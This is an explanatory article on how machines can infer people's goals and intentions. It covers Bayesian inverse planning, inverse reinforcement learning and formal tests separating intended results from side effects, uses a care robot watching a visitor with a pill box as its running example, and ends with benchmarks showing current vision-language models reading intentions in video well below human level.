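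Suppose the resident is in her bedroom at one end of a corridor, the front door is at the other end, and the visitor stands between them with the pill box. Each step has a cost of 1, and β is 1. A step the wrong way adds 2 to the cost of his plan, one for the step and one for coming back. The rest of the journey costs the same either way, so it cancels out. If he is leaving with the pills, a step towards the door therefore gets a weight of exp(0) = 1, and a step towards the bedroom gets exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of 0.88 for the step towards the door and 0.12 for the step towards the bedroom. If he is taking the pills to the resident, the two probabilities swap.

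Suppose a robot sees a man taking pills and starts with a 5% probability that he is a thief taking them for himself and a 95% probability that he is helping someone else. He then takes a step towards the door. The robot estimates that a thief would take this step with probability 0.88 and a helper with probability 0.12. It multiplies 0.05 by 0.88 to get 0.044 for the thief, and 0.95 by 0.12 to get 0.114 for the helper. The thief's share of the total is 28%, which becomes the new probability that the man is a thief. The robot repeats the calculation after each further step, starting from the updated probability.

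| Steps towards the front door | Taking the pills for himself | Taking them to the bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| One | 28% | 72% |
| Two | 74% | 26% |
| Three | 96% | 4% |

Each step multiplies the odds by about seven, so within a couple of seconds the machine's estimate shifts from very probably innocent to very probably a thief. That conclusion is only as reliable as the numbers used to reach it. With a prior of one in a thousand, the same three steps would give a 29% probability of theft. With the original prior but a β of 0.5, they would give 51%. The list of possible goals also leaves out taking expired pills to a pharmacy, which would lead a visitor to the front door too.

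### Do people reason like this?

Baker and colleagues compared the calculation with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched 99 animations of small circles moving through a simple maze. The instructions described the circles as aliens, each heading for one of three marked places. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

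In some clips, a wall with a gap in it stood between the alien and place B. If the alien went around the wall, people thought B less likely, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path didn't count against B. People were evidently comparing what the alien did with what it could have done, and the formula includes the same comparison through C. A robot in the house needs to make it too. If the visitor goes the long way around, the robot should treat that as evidence that he isn't going to the bedroom only if the short way there is open, and not if a locked door blocks it.

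In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which way the alien would go from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the model and a simple rule, based only on the alien's most recent step, that it is heading for whatever lies in that direction. The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

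| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the path | Looking back | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule: follow the last step | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning can match people's judgements very closely, but in the first experiment in the table, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model. In most of the clips, an alien headed fairly directly somewhere, so its last step revealed nearly as much as its whole path. The rule failed on a few clips where the last step was ambiguous but the earlier path wasn't. A robot may therefore seem to understand people's goals when it is only following their direction of travel, and tests with few ambiguous cases won't reveal this.

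The other warning is that no version was best at everything. Someone who changes direction may have changed his mind or may have meant to stop somewhere on the way, and the designers have to decide how likely each is. An extra stop could explain any detour, so Baker and colleagues give more complicated goals a lower prior probability. In the third experiment, people became surer of a stop when it took the alien far out of its way, or when the alien passed through the same spot from several starting points. Going through the bathroom once on his way out may mean nothing, but if the visitor does so on every visit, he probably wants something there.

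These correlations measure agreement with people, and people can be wrong. A model that matched them perfectly would also copy their mistakes about visitors.

### Learning what someone values

A single destination only crudely describes what most people want. A carer who brings the evening dose may also want to avoid waking the woman, and may walk further to do so. *Inverse reinforcement learning* represents such preferences with a reward function, which gives outcomes a numerical score. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the inverse problem is to extract the reward function from the behaviour.

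In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed three ways to infer a goal from actions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of them take a complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The third needs only a limited set of observed action sequences, which is closer to what a robot would have. All three assume that the behaviour is optimal and return a reward function under which it would be optimal.

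Many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. A score of zero for everything always works, because then no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell chose a function that puts the observed policy as far as possible ahead of the alternatives. This produces a definite answer, but the rule for choosing it comes from the algorithm's designers, and the person's behaviour doesn't support that answer over the others.

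Real behaviour is also rarely optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn from drivers, whose routes are inconsistent. Their method returns a probability for every possible route as well as a reward function. "Maximum entropy" means that among the probabilities consistent with the data, the method picks the ones that assume the least beyond it. The result looks much like the choice formula:

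P(route) ∝ exp(R)

R is the total reward along the route, and the formula rests on the assumption that a route's probability rises exponentially with R. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) include the question of whether this assumption is reasonable. The main difference from inverse planning is that the formula applies to a whole route rather than to one step at a time.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. They used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination and, from a partly completed route, the destination itself. That last task is goal inference, using preferences learned from real drivers instead of ones made up by a designer. A care robot could similarly learn the habits of a nurse who comes every day, but it would have no such record of a nephew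 on his first visit.

| Method | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plan library | Observed actions and a list of known plans | The plans that fit |
| A planner run for each goal | Observed actions, possible actions with their costs, and candidate goals with priors | A probability for each goal |
| Bayesian inverse planning | The same, with the situation at each step | A probability for each goal after every step |
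| Inverse reinforcement learning | A policy or recorded behaviour, and a description of the setting | A reward function |

### When the person may be mistaken

The corridor calculation took for granted that the visitor knew where the woman was. Baker and colleagues made a similar assumption about their aliens, which could see the whole maze, but they also sketched a more general model in which, as in theory-theory, actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. An observer then has to infer the belief and the goal together. If the belief stays the same throughout, the formula becomes:

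P(g, b | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(b) × P(a₁ | b, g) × P(a₂ | b, g) × …

The new symbol, b, is what the person believes about the situation, and P(b) is the prior probability of that belief. The choice terms no longer include the actual situation, because people choose the plan that seems easiest to them. Ying and colleagues' full version also lets beliefs change as the person observes more, and it adds up the possibilities for anything the observer can't see.

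Allowing for mistaken beliefs can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose the woman usually spends her evenings in a chair beside the front door, but tonight she has gone to lie down. The robot still gives theft a prior probability of 5%. It also estimates that one helpful visitor in five wouldn't know she had moved, so the other 95% splits into 19% for a helper who is mistaken about where she is and 76% for one who knows. After the visitor takes the same three steps towards the front door, the probability of theft is 21%, compared with 96% before. The probability is 79% for the mistaken helper and less than 1% for the helper who knows where she is.

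The robot can't tell the thief from the mistaken helper by watching more steps in the same direction, because both would take them. Knowing what the visitor has seen could help. If the robot saw him say good evening to her in the bedroom a few minutes ago, it can rule out the mistaken belief, and the probability of theft goes back to 96%.

Ying and colleagues tested a model of this kind on the slightly different question of when people think someone else is worth watching. In their study, 222 people played an online treasure hunt. To reach some of the treasure chests, a player needed an amulet, which only one of several wizards had. Another player already knew which wizard had it. On each turn, participants could either move or, for a smaller penalty, watch the other player take a step. The number of steps the model watched correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched. That is about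 as high as could be expected, since the correlation between one half of the participants and the other was 0.8.

On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, which was enough to see the other player turn towards a particular wizard. When the researchers added two more wizards, people watched for 7.0 steps. They were using the other player's movements to learn about the world. A robot could do the same, for example by learning where the medicine is from a nurse who goes straight to the top cabinet. The experiment is weaker evidence that machines can recognise someone's false beliefs, because the other player always knew the truth.

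### When the person plans badly

A low β allows only for random mistakes, made by somebody who could work out the best plan but sometimes takes a wrong step. People often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. For example, a visitor may carry the pills to the bedroom before he realises that the woman needs a glass of water, then walk back to the kitchen with the pills still in his hand. A robot that expects only random slips would treat his return as evidence that he never meant to give her the pills.

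In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a person as planning a little at a time. The person considers a limited number of future situations, sets off towards one that looks promising, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random, and the search is slightly unreliable, so the person can overlook a better option.

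Sequential Inverse Plan Search keeps a collection of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. It can also drop poor guesses and bring back a discarded goal that has become plausible again. Because it models the person as planning along the way, it can plan along the way too, which saves a great deal of computation. In a maze with three possible goals, the algorithm took an average of 0.86 seconds per step. A standard form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning took 154 seconds and did no better than chance.

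The maze contains locked doors, coloured gems and single-use keys. In one example, an agent picks up a key, sets off, and then goes back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. In another, the agent uses its key on the first door and can no longer reach the blue gem. The algorithm identified the blue gem as the goal in both cases. Eight people judged ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and the algorithm's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed random slips. In the first example, that method still favoured the yellow gem after the agent had turned back, because it treated the return as another slip. Eight people is a very small group, but the difference is large and the reason for it is clear.

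The algorithm's advantage in accuracy is mainly early in the path. A quarter of the way along, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for a method that had unrealistic access to the complete paths in advance. Three-quarters of the way along, the algorithm was still at 74%, while the other method had risen to 80%. Early accuracy matters more to a robot that may have to act before the visitor reaches the door.

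Many of these test paths came from simulated planners of the same kind that the algorithm assumes. On paths produced by five real people, three-quarters of the way through, the algorithm was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a word-building task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm needs a finite list of goals and treats each one as final, although people usually pursue one goal for the sake of another. They also stress that a machine shouldn't conclude from a failure that the person never wanted to succeed. If the visitor leaves with the pills because he couldn't wake the woman, he still came to give them to her.

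### Writing the intention as a program

In all the methods that rank goals, a designer has to supply the list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) instead gets the list from a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The aim is for a robot to learn a task from one to three demonstrations and then perform it with different objects in a different layout. Copying the demonstrator's movements would fail if the objects were somewhere else, so the system tries to infer the demonstrator's goal.

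The machine expresses its answer as a short Python program. The program takes a description of any scene and returns the goals, the order of the steps and any constraints on how to carry them out. For "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order", it would find whatever utensils are present, sort them by size, and set the goal of standing each one in the pot in turn. Because this output includes the means as well as the end state, it is closer to an intention than to a goal.

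The system first converts the recording of the demonstration into a list of objects and their positions. The vision-language model then proposes several programs, and a planner scores each one by how sensible the demonstrator's behaviour would be if that program described their true intention. The scores and any errors go back to the model, which proposes improved programs. After a few rounds, the system uses the program with the highest score.

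The scoring extends the choice formula, with one rationality parameter for the person's choice of strategy and another for how efficiently he moves. It compares the demonstration with other things the person could have done, so a detour suggests an intended stop only if a more direct route was available. It also scores programs higher for being specific. If someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" is a better explanation than "put the mug on the coaster", because few of the ways to put it there would happen to keep it upright. The same reasoning could help with the pill box. If the visitor keeps it on the side of his body away from the woman all the way down the corridor, a program that includes hiding it should score higher than one that doesn't.

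Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 tasks in a simple two-dimensional simulation, such as moving the largest triangle to one corner and the other triangles to another. They measured how often the inferred program produced the right result in a new scene, and compared this with the success rate of a version in which the vision-language model reasoned without the planner's scores.

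| Tasks | Demonstrations | With the planner's scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | Three | 59% | 22% |
| With added conditions, counting or filtering | Three | 24% | 14% |

More demonstrations helped the full system much more than the system without scores. The full system's success rates are still modest, but the tasks are hard for people too. With three demonstrations, it identified the intention more often than people did with one.

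The next test used a real robot arm on four sorting and tidying tasks, each lasting two to four minutes. From a single demonstration, the system inferred the right program for three of the four tasks, while the versions without the planner's scores got none right. In new scenes, the resulting plans achieved the demonstrator's aim 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three, compared with 10% after three without the scores. The arm sometimes missed or dropped objects when carrying out the plans, but this was a problem with its grip, not with the inferred goals. Four tasks can't show how widely the method would work, but they are good evidence that proposing plausible intentions is not enough, and that checking each one against what a sensible person would have done makes a large difference.

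The demonstrations came from people who controlled the arm through a virtual-reality headset to show it a task. This is much closer to what Kautz calls intended recognition than to keyhole recognition, and a visitor who isn't trying to show the robot anything may be harder to read. The system also keeps only the best program and discards the scores of the others, although Zandonati and colleagues suggest using that uncertainty in future to make teaching interactive. A robot that is learning to tidy a table can usually do without the other explanations. But if its best explanation of the visitor's actions were theft at 55%, with a trip to the pharmacy at 45%, it would need to consider the pharmacy before it called anyone.

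## How can a machine tell what a person meant to cause from what they merely foresaw?

Suppose Anscombe's pumping man knows about the poison and doesn't care. His goal is still to fill the tank. A machine that inferred this goal would be right but would miss what matters most to the people in the house. Knowing the goal of an act isn't enough to judge it, because one act has many effects. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) gives the example of a student who raises her hand to answer a question. She also catches the eye of someone behind her, stirs the air and hits a person who has just stood up. She deserves more blame if she raised her hand to hit him than if she only meant to answer the question.

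An effect can be an *end*, which the person acts to achieve; a *means*, which he needs to reach that end; or a *side effect*, which he foresees but doesn't act to bring about. If the visitor takes the resident's pills for himself, having them is his end, getting the box out of the house is a means, and her missed evening dose is a side effect. A man who wanted to make her ill might take the same box in the same way, but he would need her to miss the dose. The nurse would want to know which man she was dealing with, since the one who wanted the pills might leave the resident alone if he found painkillers elsewhere.

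### Would he still do it?

Inverse planning identifies a person's goal but doesn't sort the other effects of their action into those they intended and those they only foresaw. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) added a way to do this and explained it with trolley problems. In the *side-track* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A man called Hank can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead.

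The calculation starts from an *influence diagram*, a drawing of a decision with arrows running from causes to effects. Rectangles stand for choices, here whether to throw the switch. Circles stand for states of the world, such as which track the trolley takes, whom it hits and who dies. Diamonds stand for utilities, numbers for how much Hank cares about each result. If he values all lives equally, saving the five is worth 5 and the one death is worth −1. Throwing the switch also has a very small negative utility, so he won't do it for no reason.

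The machine then takes four steps:

1. It finds the best *policy*, the choice or series of choices with the highest expected utility. Hank should throw the switch, because five lives count for more than one.
2. It finds the *best foreseen outcome*, the course of events for which utility multiplied by probability is highest under that policy. This is what Hank can optimistically expect, and it leaves out any backup plans.
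3. It removes a result from the diagram, along with its value to Hank, and finds the best policy again. If the policy changes, Hank intended that result.
4. If it takes several results together to change the policy, it looks for the smallest set that does so. Otherwise, results that made no difference could slip in.

In symbols, Hank intends a set of results I if

σ\*(D without I) ≠ σ\*(D)

where D is the diagram and σ\* is the best policy for it.

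If the machine removes the death of the man on the side track from the scenario, Hank still throws the switch, so that death is a side effect. If it removes the five people, he does not throw it, so he intends to save them.

In the *loop-track* case, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits the man and stops. Throwing the switch would achieve nothing without the collision, so Hank intends the trolley to hit the man. But he does not intend to kill him, because he still throws the switch if the machine keeps the collision and removes only the death. Earlier research had found that people think throwing the switch is less permissible on the loop, although the same number of lives are at stake.

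Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also invented a layout with one person on the main track, five on the side track and nobody on a second branch with its own switch. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five. That looks terrible unless Hank also plans to throw the second switch, in which case nobody dies. The test therefore has to cover the whole plan, but a robot will often have seen only the beginning. A visitor who puts the pill box in his pocket looks like a thief, but he may only want both hands free to help the woman out of her chair.

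### From intention to permissibility

The machine doesn't know what Hank wants, so it simulates many possible Hanks with different desires. It works out what each would do, keeps the ones who would throw the switch, and counts how many of those intend the deaths. In the published version, there is a 10% chance that Hank wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. How much he values each group also varies at random.

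The machine combines the result with the number of lives saved:

permissibility = w × S₁(1 − h) + (1 − w) × S₂(n)

Here h is the probability that Hank intended harm, n is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, and w, the weight on intention, is 0.8. S₁ and S₂ are S-shaped curves that turn these numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

S₁(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−7(x − 0.7)))

S₂(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3n))

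With these settings, the side track and its reverse come out roughly as follows:

| | Saves five, kills one | Saves one, kills five |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he intended harm | 8% | 49% |
| Intention score | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Lives score | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Permissibility | 0.81 | 0.22 |

The number of lives has its own score and is also evidence about what Hank wants, because someone who sends a trolley towards five people to save one is more likely to want people dead.

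To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed 100 people online 11 versions of the side track dilemma. Each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, and at least one track held only one person. In every version they analysed, Hank threw the switch. People said whether this was permissible, whether he did it to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it to save those on the main track. They also rated whether he thought all lives should count equally or only loved ones mattered. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers. When Hank saved his brother, people inferred that he put loved ones first. They were most likely to think he intended to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother.

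The strong correlation isn't evidence that the removal test can separate means from side effects, because all 11 versions had the side-track layout, where the people on the side track were never a means of stopping the trolley. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked the model's prediction only against the direction of the published difference. If the collision counts as harm, everyone who throws the switch on the loop intends harm, and the formula gives a permissibility of about 0.16, down from 0.81. The experiment didn't check whether people's judgements fall that far.

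In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) used moving scenes instead of written stories like Hank's. They argue that observers infer a person's mental states and what his action caused before they judge him, rather than judging directly from visual features. They tested the predictions of a model based on this idea in three experiments.

### A broken window and a woken child

The same test works on less deadly cases. A neighbour sees through a window that a woman has fallen in her home. The door is locked, so he breaks the window and climbs in, and the noise wakes a child upstairs. Say that reaching the woman is worth 100 to him, the repair bill −5 and waking the child −2.

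Breaking the window gives him 93, and doing nothing gives him 0. If the child didn't wake, the total would be 95 and he would still break the window, so waking the child is a side effect. The repair bill is also a side effect, since he would still break the window if the repair were free. But if breaking the glass didn't open a way in, he would get only the bill and the crying child, a total of −7, and he wouldn't break it. The opening in the glass is a means, so he intends it. A robot could truthfully report that he broke the window on purpose, and most people would still thank him.

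Now suppose that the child is old enough to unlock the door, and the neighbour bangs on the window to wake her. If the glass breaks, waking the child is the means and breaking the window is a side effect. The blow and the noise could be the same whether he wants to wake her or climb in, so the robot can't tell which he intends from those alone. It might learn more from what he does next. If the child wakes but the glass holds, a man who wants to climb in will hit it again, while a man who wants the door unlocked will stop and wait. People generally try again when they don't get a result they intended, but not when a side effect fails to happen.

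### Where the definitions disagree

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use a slightly different test. They ask whether the person would still have a reason to act if the result were going to happen anyway. If the window were going to break anyway, the neighbour would have no reason to throw his stone, so he intends to break it.

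Testing whether a person intended each result separately can fail when they had more than one sufficient reason to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb because he wants to kill both his cousin Rufus and Rufus's lunch companion, Sibella. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were going to die anyway, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were. Testing each death separately would therefore lead to the conclusion that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by testing the two deaths together.

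Their answers also depend on what else the person could have done. Suppose someone can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the effort of a rescue. He saves George, because that is worth 9 to him and saving the other two is worth 8.5. When his choice is compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, but when it is compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes clean. A robot that compared a visitor's action only with doing nothing would miss such motives.

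The choice of variables matters just as much. If the diagram for the loop track treats "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" as a single event, Hank intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is appropriate if Hank can't even imagine hitting the man without killing him. But whoever draws the diagram has to decide whether Hank can imagine that, and their decision can determine whether the death counts as intended.

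Lawyers also have a category for some of the side effects that these tests leave out. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes a legal standard for judging software from the law on people. In its main example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Their deaths are a side effect, and he would have planted the bomb on an empty plane. English law can still treat him as intending them. Under the direction from the case of Woollin, a jury may find intention if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant knew it. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*, to distinguish it from *direct intent*, which covers ends and means.

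If the bomb works only one time in ten, the passengers' deaths are far from certain when the man plants it. Ashton's definition covers this case because it also depends on how likely the side effect is if the man gets what he wants. If the plane explodes, the passengers almost certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths even if the bomb turns out to be a dud. Ashton also discusses an exception for people who are trying to prevent the harm they risk, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house.

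Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, return to direct intent only. In their definition, a person intends a result if some other action would have been just as good for him had it guaranteed the same result. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money without the fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

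| Definition | Test | Does the plane bomber intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Would removing the result change his plan? | No |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Would he lose his reason to act if the result happened anyway? | No |
| Ashton | Is it his end or means, or was he almost certain it would follow? | Yes, obliquely |
| Ward and colleagues | Would another action be as good if it guaranteed the result? | No |

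Ward and colleagues also disagree with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about results that depend on luck. They imagine a program that recommends videos and scores best when the viewer falls asleep with the app running, though it can't influence whether that happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which picks out the best result the program thinks possible, the program intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues count a result as intended only if the program believes it can affect it.

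The disagreement over the plane matters more for a robot. For predicting what the pill thief will do next, the "no" answers are more useful, because he won't come back to make sure the woman has missed her dose. For blame, Ashton's category seems closer to what people care about, since belief counted for more than desire in Cushman's welding stories. Levine and colleagues also discuss the well-known finding that people tend to call a side effect intentional when it is bad, even if the person has said he doesn't care about it, but less so when it is good. This difference is much smaller when people are asked whether the side effect was his "intention".

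However, a person can obliquely intend a result without being to blame for it. The neighbour who was sure the noise would wake the child obliquely intended to wake her, but nobody would hold it against him. A robot would do better to record separately what a person was trying to achieve and what he knew would follow, because "intended" can mean either.

All these tests require the observer to know what the person wants and believes. Ward and colleagues also propose a version that relies only on behaviour, in which the observer guarantees a result and checks whether the behaviour changes. They tried it on the language model GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its earlier answer was meant to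 get him help.

Another trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had wanted him to learn how. More likely, the extra sentence revealed what the text was about. The test could mislead in the kitchen too. If the robot announces that the woman has already had her pills and the visitor puts the box back, he may have been trying to help her, or he may have been stealing the pills and just realised that the robot was watching.

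### Presuming good intentions

When an act has both a good and a bad effect, and nothing shows which one the person intended, people overwhelmingly assume it was the good one. Levine and colleagues showed this in two online experiments, with 169 and 165 adults after exclusions. Each participant read one story about a man who throws a switch, then chose whether he did it to save the people on the main track or to kill those on the side track.

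| What happens | What the story says about his aim | Chose "to save" | Called it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five saved, one killed | Nothing | 98% | 72% |
| Five saved, one killed | He wants to save the five | 98% | 78% |
| Five saved, one killed | He wants to kill the one | 33% | 49% |
| One saved, five killed | Nothing | 95% | 30% |
| One saved, five killed | He wants to save the one | 98% | 35% |
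| One saved, five killed | He wants to kill the five | 18% | 18% |

The reversed story rules out the explanation that readers were only counting lives. A man who redirects a trolley from one person to five has given some evidence that he wants people dead, yet 54 of 57 readers still thought he was trying to save the one. (The permissibility ratings, 72% and 30%, are also fairly close to the 81% and 22% that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' formula gives.)

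Preschool children do something similar, though less consistently. In the story they were given, a girl puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies but sends it to eat a sixth child's. When the story didn't mention her aim, 66% of the children said she hadn't made the sixth child sad on purpose. The figure was 60% when she wanted to protect the five cookies and 14% when she wanted the squirrel to eat the sixth child's.

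Levine and colleagues call this assumption a good intention prior and compare it to the presumption of innocence. A designer could give a robot the same prior but would have to choose its strength, which can decide whether the robot suspects the visitor in the corridor. These results don't supply a number, because if 95% of readers choose "to save", each of them may be nearly certain or only slightly inclined that way.

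A robot also needs to see a good effect before it can presume that someone intended it. When the visitor carries off the woman's pill box, a robot that can read the date on the label can tell that he may be clearing out expired medicine. If it can't read the date, it sees only that she is losing her pills, and has no good effect to credit him with even if it was designed to assume good intentions. Knowing more about the household could therefore protect visitors from being misjudged as much as a stronger assumption of good intentions would.

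The robot can presume that someone has good intentions without going along with what they are doing. Most readers of the reversed story thought the man meant well but shouldn't have thrown the switch. Similarly, the robot can assume that a visitor with a second evening dose is trying to help and still warn him not to give it.

Presuming good intentions will benefit some thieves, especially those who learn to give a respectable-looking reason. Levine and colleagues expect information about a person's character or history to override the presumption, but they do not say how much would be needed. They also note that their participants generally came from fairly stable, non-violent homes, and that people who see more deliberate harm might presume less. A robot could likewise adjust its presumption to past experience, but it could then suspect every visitor because of one theft.

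### Do language models separate means from side effects?

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, both since superseded, on this distinction. People rated the harm in a story as less permissible and more intended when it was a necessary means than when it was a side effect. Both models' permissibility ratings correlated with people's, but when asked about intention, the models often gave noncommittal answers or the lowest possible rating. GPT-4 had also helped to write the stories, and it had trouble keeping means and side effects distinct when it wrote both versions at once.

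Several newer tests compare the side track with the *footbridge* case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models, like people, judged pushing the man less acceptable than diverting the trolley. But the footbridge case both makes the man a means of stopping the trolley and requires Hank to push him. The paper attributes the models' different judgements to the push, which they have learned people find especially objectionable.

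Models' answers to the footbridge problem also vary with its wording. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), four OpenAI models all chose to save the most lives in the ordinary trolley problem once the test removed confusing features from the prompts. In the footbridge problem, the reasoning models made that choice 43% or 71% of the time under some wordings. If rewording the question can change a model's answer that much, its answer to a single wording is weak evidence of how it judges harm used as a means.

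Agreement on the side track is even less informative. All five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) answered that Hank may pull the lever and labelled their reasoning utilitarian. A model that only counted lives would also permit pulling the lever on the loop track.

*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten smaller models. By default, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm. The models also followed rules such as "don't kill" more reliably than they compared amounts of harm. A model can get the footbridge case right by following a rule against direct harm, without grasping what Hank is trying to do. That rule would help little with the neighbour's window, where the blow is the same whether he wants to climb in or wake the child. The model would have to work out which result he needed.

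## How well do current AI models read people's intentions?

The trolley stories described in words who was standing where and what each switch did. A home robot has to start from video, and the vision-language models tested so far are much worse than people at working out what is happening in a video and why. Models do much better when other software gives them an organized record of what each person did and saw. Even then, a model that can answer questions about people's minds may fail to act on its answers.

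### Goals in real videos

Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, built EscherVerse, a set of 8,000 test questions about real online videos. The questions cover how objects move, how a scene looks from someone else's position and what people are trying to do. Eleven trained annotators answered all of them and averaged 90.62%; the lowest score was 84.81%. The best of 27 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.26%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 53.24%.

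One of Gu and colleagues' categories, action and intent, covers questions about movements and the purposes behind them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69.53% of these questions right and GPT-5 got 64.66%, both higher than their overall scores. This doesn't show that intentions are easier to read, and the gap between models and people on intentions alone is unclear because the paper gives no human scores by category. When Gu and colleagues compared questions about goals with questions about physical motion on the same videos, three models did about equally well on both.

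To check whether the models failed because they couldn't make out what was in the picture, Gu and colleagues paired 200 of the questions with simpler ones about the same frames, such as whether an object was there or what action was going on. Six of the seven models got between 70.5% and 86% of the simpler questions right, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the harder ones. Only the smallest model did about equally badly on both. So a model might correctly report that the visitor is holding a pill box but fail to work out what he is doing with it.

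Gu and colleagues sorted 300 wrong answers by cause. The most common cause was losing track of what happened where and when (29%), followed by taking the wrong viewpoint (24%). Only 7% came from connecting an action with the wrong goal, slightly less than the share they attributed to ambiguous questions. A robot that misjudges the visitor's goal may therefore have made an earlier mistake, such as losing track of which box he put back.

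Training on questions about intentions helps a little. Training a small model on 1,409 such examples raised its score on a separate set of intention questions from 50.2% to 57.5%. But training it on the same number of examples about physical motion raised the score to 54.5%, so more than half of the gain may have come from general practice with this kind of test.

The comparison with people isn't perfectly fair to either side. The models received only 16 frames from each clip, whereas a robot that watches continuously would have more information. But Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to vet the questions, which may have favoured questions it could answer.

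The bigger limitation is that the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, date from 2025. Gu and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Sol to sort their questions by type but did not test it. Two related studies of newer models suggest that the difficulty remains. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026), people and models watched from a robot's point of view and predicted who was about to interact with it. The models often based their predictions only on whether somebody was approaching. This resembles the last-step rule in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, which failed in ambiguous cases. When one model reasoned before answering, it identified 72% of the people who went on to interact, up from 36%, but its overall score, which also penalises false alarms, rose only from 0.42 to 0.47. The results are preliminary, and this comparison used just 100 cases.

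*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) also found a problem with false alarms. In clips that showed only a near miss, a human expert wrongly warned of a collision 22.2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than three times as often. Predicting a collision differs from reading an intention, and newer models may well score higher on EscherVerse. Still, a care robot that raised false alarms this often would interrupt many harmless visits.

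### Picking an intention and thinking of one

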